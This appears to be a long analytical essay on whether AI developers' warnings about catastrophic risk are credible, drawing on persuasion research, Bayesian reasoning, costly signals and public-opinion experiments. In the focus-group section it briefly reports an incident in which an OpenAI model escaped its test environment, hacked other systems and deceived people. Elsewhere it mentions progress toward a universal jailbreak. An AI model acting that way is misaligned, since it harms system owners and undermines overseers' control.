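The former environmental lawyer's past could suggest a knowledge bias, meaning that his experience had given him a one-sided picture of the facts. When he defended the river, participants thought he was sincere but doubted that he was right. His audience could suggest a reporting bias, which is a listener's belief that a speaker has a motive to hide his real views. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants doubted his sincerity too. In both cases he persuaded people less than a candidate whose speech went against what they expected of him.

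People who think a company is honest may still suspect it of bias. Wallace, a researcher who studies bias in sources, gave Courthouse News the example of a grandmother who calls her grandson the best soccer player around. People think she is honest but still don't believe her.

Wood notes that some experiments found no advantage in speaking against one's interest. In one, by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but persuaded as well as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. Wood also predicted that the advantage would disappear when a message was very far from the listener's opinion, because the listener would not find it plausible that the facts had prompted it. If so, people who find human extinction through AI absurd will look for some other explanation of a developer's warning, however much the warning seems to harm the developer's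 interests.

Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, found another limit on the trust people gain by arguing against their own interest. They asked 66 Ohio State University students to judge the author of an essay about who should receive a university scholarship. In one version, only one student could win, and the author was a finalist. Readers trusted him more when he recommended a rival than when he recommended himself. In another version, the scholarships would go to a whole group. The author, who was Black, surprised readers when he recommended the children of alumni over minority students, but they did not trust him more for it. Petty and colleagues suggest that going against one's own group can look disloyal as well as selfless.

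This may matter for AI employees who criticise their industry. If they resign or lose shares, that personal sacrifice should make them more believable, but colleagues and some listeners may see them as disloyal. But the experiment concerned ethnic and family groups, and people may expect less loyalty to an employer.

Trust also affects how carefully people examine an argument. In earlier work by Priester and Petty, people who trusted a speaker for going against his own interest paid less attention to how strong his arguments were. The effect was clearest among people who did not much enjoy thinking hard. In the scholarship research, by contrast, surprise without added trust led readers to examine the arguments more closely. People may therefore scrutinize a weak argument less when it comes from a developer that appears to be warning against its own interest than when it comes from one whose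 motives they suspect.

### Why an AI warning is a hard case

The criminal in the 1966 experiment obviously stood to gain from weaker courts, but it is much harder to say what an AI developer gains or loses from a warning. A chief executive who says AI could kill everyone might frighten customers, worry investors and encourage lawmakers to restrict the company.

But the same warning might also help the company. Investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to be catastrophic could also be very profitable. Users may want to try a model that its makers considered almost too capable to release. Officials may ask the company to help write the rules, and rules with high fixed costs are easier for a large developer to bear than for a small rival. In a securities filing, a warning also gives the company some protection if shareholders later complain that it hid a risk. Because of these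 benefits, the warning is not clearly against the developer's interest, so listeners have less reason to apply augmentation. The benefits do not show, however, that any developer warns in order to obtain them.

Developers probably lose even fewer sales when their warnings are about future models, as they typically are. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman described the current model as comparatively safe and later ones as potentially dangerous. A carmaker would lose far more sales by calling the cars in its showrooms deadly than by saying the same of cars it might build in ten years.

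Even listeners who rule out a reporting bias may suspect a knowledge bias. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they built the company's first model. A listener can accept that they are sincere and still wonder whether their evidence would have convinced someone who started out unworried. The same doubt applies to engineers who joined a company because they thought the fears were silly and now report that its models are safe.

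Developers also know more about their models than almost anyone else, which gives their possible bias more influence. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) had people estimate the value of used cars after seeing estimates from others who had examined them. Some of these sources knew a lot about mechanics, and some were friends of the buyer or seller. A source's bias had a larger effect on the participants' judgements when the source was an expert. The participants were told which sources were friends of the buyer or seller, but people who hear an AI developer's warning have to guess which way the developer is biased.

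Admitting a fault can help the speaker. In Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005), the psychologist Kipling Williams describes a tactic called "stealing thunder", in which a defence lawyer raises the worst evidence against the client before the prosecution does, which weakens its effect. A developer that publishes its model's failures and explains them itself may benefit in the same way. That is a reason to check the explanation, but the disclosure is still useful because the public learns about the failures.

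### How much a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, makes it possible to put the problem in numbers. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real company. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. The listener then hears a company warn about it. The new belief should be:

P(high | warning) = P(warning | high) × P(high) ÷ [P(warning | high) × P(high) + P(warning | low) × P(low)]

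If a company warns with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.1 when it is low, a warning should raise a listener's belief that the risk is high from 10% to 47%. In 1,000 such situations, the risk would be high in 100, and the company would warn in 80 of those. The risk would be low in the other 900, and the company would warn in 90 of those. Of the 170 warnings, 80 would be correct, which is 47%.

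If the company benefits from warnings and would warn with probability 0.6 even when the risk is low, it still gives 80 correct warnings but now also gives 540 false ones. Only 80 of the 620 warnings are correct, so the belief that the risk is high rises to 13%.

Finally, a company might issue both warnings and reassurances whatever the truth is. The listener then learns nothing about the risk from either message, so their belief stays at 10%.

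| The listener's assumption about the company | Chance of a warning if risk is high | Chance of a warning if risk is low | Belief after a warning | Belief if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns mainly when worried | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Often warns anyway | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Issues both messages regardless | 1 | 1 | 10% | does not arise |

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the company is to give it when the risk is high than when it is low. The first company is eight times as likely to warn when the risk is high, while the second is only a third more likely. The second company may be honest and right about the danger, but its warning is weak evidence because it would probably have given it even if the risk were low.

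Most listeners are unsure which kind of company they are hearing from. Suppose someone gives equal odds to the first two kinds. After a warning, that person should raise their estimate of the probability of a high risk to 20%. They should also think it 78% likely that the company is the kind that often warns anyway, because such companies produce most of the warnings. A listener can reasonably become more worried about AI and more suspicious of the developer at the same time. This may explain some of the mixed reactions in polls on trust in AI leaders.

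Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. If two unconnected companies of the first kind both warned, the belief would rise to 88%. A second warning from the same company, with no new evidence, should hardly change the belief. The warnings of the three chief executives who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 fall somewhere in between, because the executives ran separate companies but read much of the same research and had similar commercial interests.

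The example also shows that a developer's messages can be informative even if it alternates between warnings and reassurances. They are worthless only if the developer would have issued them regardless of the actual risk. A listener can learn something from Anthropic's reassurance about Fable 5 if the company would have held the model back after worse test results. Outsiders cannot know this directly, but they can look at what the company has given up in the past.

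### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, do not bind the sender and cannot be checked by the listener. They can still be informative if both parties want the same thing. For example, a passenger who tells the driver that the bridge ahead is down has no reason to lie, because both want to reach their destination safely.

A similar argument gives some reason to believe AI developers. Their staff would also die if AI wiped out humanity, so they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone about the danger. But a developer and the public may disagree about how much risk a given profit justifies, and about who should control the technology. A developer that wants to avoid extinction can still benefit from exaggerating the risk to get rules that suit it, or from playing the risk down to avoid being stopped.

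A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a speaker who did not believe the message. The total cost matters less than the difference in cost between a speaker who believes the message and one who does not. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $300 million in sales. A developer that expected an early release to cost it $250 million in lawsuits and lost business would lose only $50 million overall by waiting, while one that thought the model harmless would lose the full $300 million. If waiting earned a reputation for caution worth $100 million, only the worried developer would wait, and outsiders could learn something from the delay. If the reputation were worth $400 million, both would wait and outsiders would learn nothing.

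The example assumes the developer would pay for the harm it caused. In a real catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people, and a bankrupt company could not compensate them. A worried but selfish developer would therefore save less by waiting and might release the model anyway. That makes a long delay better evidence of concern for others, unless the developer is rewarded for it in some other way.

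A pause in training could cost a developer more than any other signal it could send. The developer keeps paying for chips and staff while its next model falls behind schedule, and rivals that keep training gain ground and may overtake it. But the developer may also benefit if it needed the time anyway, for example to repair its security, or if the pause brings good publicity. A short pause after an incident, like the one OpenAI took in September 2026, is therefore weaker evidence than a long pause while rivals continue. Calling for everyone to pause requires less sacrifice, and may even benefit a developer that is behind.

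Delaying a release costs sales, but the developer can still use the model internally and may attract attention by withholding it. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, its launch partners gained a head start in repairing their software, and Anthropic gained a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell widely. Anthropic also gave up about two months of income from a general release. The size of that loss depends on how many customers would have paid for the model and whether Anthropic had the computing capacity to serve them, and an outsider cannot easily estimate either. The delay was more than a costless statement, but by itself it cannot show whether Anthropic was worried or saw a commercial advantage in waiting.

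A developer risks little by supporting binding rules until a legislature is close to passing them. Even then, competitors would face compliance costs too, and an established company may be better able to pay for lawyers and testing. Altman supported a national regulator in 2023, but Congress did not create one, so OpenAI faced no compliance costs from it that year. His support would have been more convincing if he had backed a particular bill, with penalties that would hurt OpenAI more than smaller companies, and had kept backing it while lobbyists tried to weaken it. People who want stricter rules for other reasons, such as rival industries or safety groups, may welcome a developer's support, but their approval is not evidence that the developer means it.

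Outside audits take staff time, expose trade secrets and may produce an embarrassing result. The auditors may gain fees or access, and the developer may gain a favourable report to show to customers. Unlike the other signals, audits are useful mainly because they let someone else check what the developer says. For that, the auditor needs enough access to find problems and the freedom to publish them. An audit is also more useful if the developer has said beforehand what it will do if it fails the audit. Anthropic's disclosure that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was better evidence of its candour than a list of passed tests would have been. The stealing-thunder research is a reason for caution here, since the institute might have published the result itself.

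### Losing trust and winning it back

Companies seldom send expensive signals, so people also rely on a speaker's record. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He and his colleagues gave participants 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would affect their trust. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report a reanalysis of the data in which, on a scale from −7 to 7, the average piece of bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average piece of good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic's explanation was that bad events tend to be definite, such as an accident or a lie, while good performance often consists of nothing going wrong.

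Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. But White and Eiser found that it does not hold everywhere. They described 12 events to participants as having happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals.

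People seem to accept news more readily when it fits what they already think. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also found that people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry affected how they responded to news about it. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and contacted them again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, but people's earlier attitudes still largely predicted their later ones. An AI incident would therefore probably damage a developer's standing more among people who already distrusted it than among people who liked its products.

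White and Eiser also compared how policies and single events affect trust. A good policy raised trust in nuclear managers about twice as much as a single good event, by 1.69 points against 0.83 on a scale from −3 to 3. The gap was much smaller for bad news. A developer might therefore gain more trust from a standing rule about when it will release models than from one cautious release, as long as it keeps to the rule.

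Eiser and White also wanted to know which mistakes people forgive. They borrowed four categories from signal detection theory. A risk manager can correctly warn of a danger (a hit), correctly say there is none (an all clear), warn of a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to warn of a real one (a miss). In each case, the manager can be open with the public about what happened or keep it quiet. Participants rated how each of these eight events at a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers.

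In one description, managers shut the plant and warned local residents because of what turned out to be a faulty warning system. This open false alarm raised trust more than an open hit did. A false alarm that managers kept from residents did not lower trust. Only a concealed miss damaged trust badly. Managers lost much less trust when they admitted that a toxic release had happened because they ignored signs of corrosion.

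These findings favour developers that warn early and report their mistakes. But participants were reacting to one-sentence descriptions, and forgiving a company is harder when it has actually released something toxic nearby. In a related experiment, one doctor's mistaken judgement that a situation was safe lowered trust in that doctor and, to a lesser extent, in doctors generally. Similarly, if one AI developer hides a failure, people may become less willing to believe other developers' reassurances.

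### False alarms about tornadoes

Eiser and White tested only single events and expected that people would not tolerate several false alarms in a row. Weather researchers have much more experience with repeated alarms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to warnings.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found little evidence that false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and compared the answers with each county's warning record. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything,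 more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay attention to the weather notice both the warnings and the mistakes.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, got a different answer. They surveyed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. In counties with a higher share of false alarms, people were less likely to take shelter or seek more information. The correlation with taking shelter was weak, at about −0.2, and the researchers advised caution. The local false-alarm rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. If people hadn't noticed the false alarms, it is hard to see how these changed their behaviour, so some other difference between the counties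 may be responsible.

One likely reason the two studies disagree is that Lim and colleagues' data included few places where warnings were usually right, which made an effect harder to detect. False alarms made up about 87% of warnings in the average participant's county, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

Casualty figures give some support to the forecasters' fears. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found more deaths and injuries in areas of the United States where false alarms were more common, after allowing for factors such as tornado strength. Their method does not rely on people's memories, but it cannot show what the victims did when they heard the warning.

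Other results suggest that how a warning is given matters as much as the error rate. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, reducing the share of false alarms did not significantly change how far people complied with winter weather warnings. Stating the probability of bad weather did help, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that frequent false alarms make people less likely to act before a hazard, and advises agencies to be open about their errors, since this can reduce scepticism about both the warning and the agency. Overall, the evidence supports a modest cry-wolf effect in some circumstances, but gives no reason to think that a few unfulfilled warnings will make people stop listening.

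### Applying this to a hazard that has not occurred

Most warnings about human extinction from AI have no deadline, so nobody can classify them as hits or false alarms, or calculate how often a developer has been wrong. A tornado warning, by contrast, covers a particular area and period, so people soon find out whether it was right. Humanity's survival so far is also less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone alive to judge an extinction warning will have seen only warnings that did not come true. A warning that led people to prevent a disaster would look the same afterward as a mistaken one.

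The National Weather Service also doesn't sell what it warns about. People may tolerate its mistakes because they see no reason for it to exaggerate, and they might be less patient with a company that could profit from the attention. The nuclear managers in Eiser and White's experiment are a closer comparison, since they ran the plant they were warning about. But they shut it down when they gave the alarm, which cost them money. Their example applies to a developer that stops something it is doing when it warns, and applies much less to one that publishes a warning in an essay and carries on.

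Tornado research also measures whether people go to a safe room, which is quick and easy. Households have no comparable precaution against a catastrophe caused by AI, so message tests about AI measure worry or support for policies, which people can express without giving anything up. Evidence that false alarms do not stop people from sheltering therefore does not show that they will keep supporting AI regulation after years of warnings.

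The research on openness is easier to apply, because people can see how a developer handles smaller failures without waiting for a catastrophe. They can find out whether it promptly reported a security breach or corrected a misleading test result. They can also check narrower predictions. Altman said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, that would support his judgement of the technology's progress more than his judgement of its safety.

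Developers can make their warnings easier to assess by saying how confident they are in each part. The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* describes an experiment with two sources, one confident about everything and the other confident about some things and less sure of others. People normally prefer a confident source, but they found the second more believable when the first turned out to be wrong about something it had stated confidently and the second about something it had been unsure of. Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which at least shows he thinks this is less likely than not. His estimate would be easier to evaluate if he also said which events over the next year or two would lead him to raise or lower it.

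## Experiments on who gives the warning and what it is about

Psychologists used messages about river pollution, court powers and scholarships to learn how people judge self-interested speakers. Fewer researchers have tested messages about AI, and most of them varied the subject of the message but not the speaker, which isolates the effect of the content. To isolate the effect of the speaker, researchers have to attribute the same message to different people or organizations.

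It is easy to confuse the effect of who wrote a warning with the effect of what it says. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) assigned each participating AI expert one of four passages: one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. If Russell's readers became more worried than Aschenbrenner's, this design could not show whether Russell's reputation or his arguments were the cause.

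### Three executives and one incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to find a script that would build support for safety rules.

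The July script's reason to worry about catastrophic risks was that Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious removed the three names and described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The firm reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

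These results don't show that company heads make poor messengers, even for conservatives. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores, and people in a focus group influence one another. Between the rounds, the firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, which did better. It also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, after which participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That admission might have won over some sceptics by itself. And because the July script named three men together, conservatives may have objected to one of them rather than to executives in general.

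Even a large randomised trial of the same two scripts would not measure the effect of the speaker, because the scripts offered different kinds of evidence. The first relied on three people's predictions, while the second described something that had already happened. Someone who suspects Altman of exaggerating to impress investors can dismiss his forecast and still accept that a model broke into other people's systems.

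The August script may also have worked partly because it told a story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis, on 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim, while others used statistics to describe the size of the problem. All the stories increased concern, but those about individuals did so significantly more, and participants' ratings of the stories' vividness accounted for the difference. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, described the only invented future event in the set. Vividness can therefore persuade people without a real incident, so it is hard to tell how much of the August script's effect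 came from the facts and how much from the storytelling.

### The same message from different sources

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an online experiment that included AI companies as a source. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each viewed, for 40 seconds, a mock post on the Chinese social network Weibo about an AI risk. Zhang attributed the post to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. The risk was either visible or invisible, which made twelve versions of the post. Participants rated the credibility of the information and their fear of AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post.

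The design could show whether people find a risk warning less credible from an AI company than from a scientist, and whether the company's warning reduces their trust in AI more. Zhang released the raw data in June 2026 without findings, so the study has no results on either question yet. Only about 53 people saw each version, or 106 for each source. A comparison between groups of 106 can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller gap between companies and scientists. Zhang also did not vary whether participants learned what a company stood to gain.

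*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports results from a larger sample of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. Others read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. Each text cited either scientists or a news article, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5.

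The positive text raised this rating by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it cited scientists and by 30.4 when it cited the news. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge.

This is good evidence that content can matter much more than the speaker, but the experiment varied the speaker only slightly. One version said "a recent scientific study" where the other said "a recent news article", and most of the remaining words were identical. The news articles were also reporting research, so readers had little reason to trust one version more. Neither scientists nor journalists had an obvious financial interest in the claims that might have made readers suspicious. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that later studies look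 at how messages like these interact with trust in particular institutions, such as technology companies and governments.

They also found that people who read the negative text said they would use AI chatbots less in future, by 9.3 points on a similar scale, although it did not change their stated preference for AI-enabled thermostats or fridges. If a warning about catastrophe had the same effect, developers would lose some business by issuing one. This is very uncertain, because the text was about electricity, and what people say in a survey is a poor guide to what they buy.

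### How much trust AI scientists start with

People have opinions about those who work on AI before they read any particular warning. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) measured these opinions in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, using the Annenberg survey of a national panel of American adults. Participants rated AI scientists, scientists in general and climate scientists from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable). The table gives the average scores for AI and science in general from February 2025 (1,716 participants) and for climate science from November 2023.

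| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

People rate AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. Most people seem to accept that AI scientists know their subject, but have more doubts about their values and honesty. These doubts are closer to suspecting a reporting bias than a knowledge bias. Familiarity with AI had not improved overall views of AI scientists, which did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025 even as more Americans started using AI.

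The survey question was about AI scientists, though, not executives or companies. Some respondents may have pictured a university professor and others an engineer at OpenAI. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked directly about developers in a poll of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

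Walter and colleagues found small political differences. Liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. This is somewhat at odds with the July dial tests, where liberals and conservatives reacted differently to the three executives. Politics may affect opinions of certain speakers more than opinions of AI. Similarly, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue among American adults, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

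A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one person in five trusted nobody. People who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on the companies that make it. Developers' messages may therefore have the most influence on the people least able to check them, although the survey did not test how people responded to actual messages.

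### Do catastrophic warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics often say the extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

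Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

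The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
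| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict. Only the February increase of 0.18 is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjust for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

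The fall of 0.42 in rated impact deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect is also plausible, because someone who has just read about human extinction might well see biased hiring software as a smaller problem. But the June experiment was larger and found a slight rise. That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, based on the published figures, so the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The experiments also differed in other ways. Half of the May participants were British, and each person rated one statement about immediate harms, whereas the June participants rated several. Nobody has tested whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

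Participants in June rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and thought AI less capable of causing them. They also rated the two kinds of risk as roughly equal in impact, which is surprising because existential risks could end humanity. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates a serious harm 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

The experiments are limited because reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for years. Still, the critics' claim in its simplest form, that a person who worries more about extinction will worry less about present harms, looks wrong.

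Extinction warnings could still crowd out attention to other harms in institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure social, economic and environmental harms that researchers have already documented.

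*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds weaknesses in several of them. One step holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws effort away from current harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and it isn't clear that more investment would leave current harms neglected. Another step concerns the prominence of technology executives. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms, but it is doubtful that they owe their prominence to the extinction debate. These objections show that the critics haven't proved their claim about institutions, but they don't disprove it. A survey experiment couldn't disprove it either, because the evidence would have to come from budgets,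 hearings and news coverage.

### Why extinction came last in a message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

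Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. They ranked last or second-to-last among the six themes in most demographic groups, and their best rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down its average. This happened to the mental health theme, whose average rises to zero without the message about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality. The researchers were also writing to advise campaigners, and the lead author works for the Seismic Foundation. But they believe that AI could cause human extinction and want governments to prevent it, so they had no evident reason to want the extinction theme to fail.

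They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these, and the first fits the results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction, which the researchers suspect was partly due to worries about global security. The messages that did worst were about AI itself wiping out humanity, so the results don't show that catastrophe in general is a weak theme.

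This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk raise concern, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate each risk separately, so concern about one risk could rise without concern about another falling. Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages, where one theme could gain only if another lost.

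Suppose a woman rates her worry about extinction at 4 out of 10 and her worry about jobs at 8. After she reads some headlines about extinction, her worry about extinction rises to 5 and her worry about jobs stays at 8. In Hoes and Gilardi's design, this counts as a successful warning that didn't distract her from jobs. In Trippenbach and colleagues' design, she still picks the message about jobs every time. Her choice would be more useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, and her ratings to someone who wants to know whether extinction warnings harm other causes.

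People may find a message compelling and still not act on it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People can also support rules that might help prevent extinction without fearing extinction themselves. Engagious found in July that participants backed six specific measures whether or not they were worried about future catastrophes. The measures in its script included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

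### Fear, hope and an evening at Harvard

The tone of a warning can also affect how people respond. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One covered only the dangers, a more hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one began with the dangers and then described the efforts.

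The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. But readers found that article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not significant. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more likely to think that regulation would work. Fear and a belief that something can be done both seem to increase support for rules, but an article that produces more of one may produce less of the other. The student wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference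 between the articles could have affected the results. The student also admitted to having tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Developers' announcements often resemble the mixed article, describing a danger and then the company's plan for dealing with it. The mixed article raised perceived risk less than the frightening one, so a developer that follows its warning with a plan may alarm people less than a campaigner who describes only the danger. However, the articles did not come from developers, and readers might be more sceptical of a plan that a company has an interest in promoting.

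Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer message. Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. He then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a member of the physics department, who put counterarguments to him, and afterward they took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

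Survey participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only in large steps. 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

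Newcomers changed their minds most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the counterarguments may have meant more to experts, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

People had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing an hour of arguments for it. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if they were less convinced than those who stayed, the results overstate the change. The speaker, who had a book to promote, co-wrote the study, and it had no control group. *Paper Summary: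 The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes an earlier study with a similar weakness, since everyone received the same message and answered questions before and after it.

The direction of the Harvard result is believable because Hoes and Gilardi found a rise in concern using random assignment and a proper control group. The size of the Harvard effect should not be generalized to the public. Since everyone in the Harvard audience heard the same speaker, the result doesn't show whether an AI executive would have persuaded them more or less than Soares did.

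### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows how much of a warning's effect depends on what the speaker stands to gain. To test this, researchers would give every participant the same text of perhaps 200 words, with a warning that future AI systems could escape human control and kill large numbers of people, and a call for governments to test new models before release. They would randomly attribute the text to the chief executive of an AI developer, a former employee of the same company or an independent scientist.

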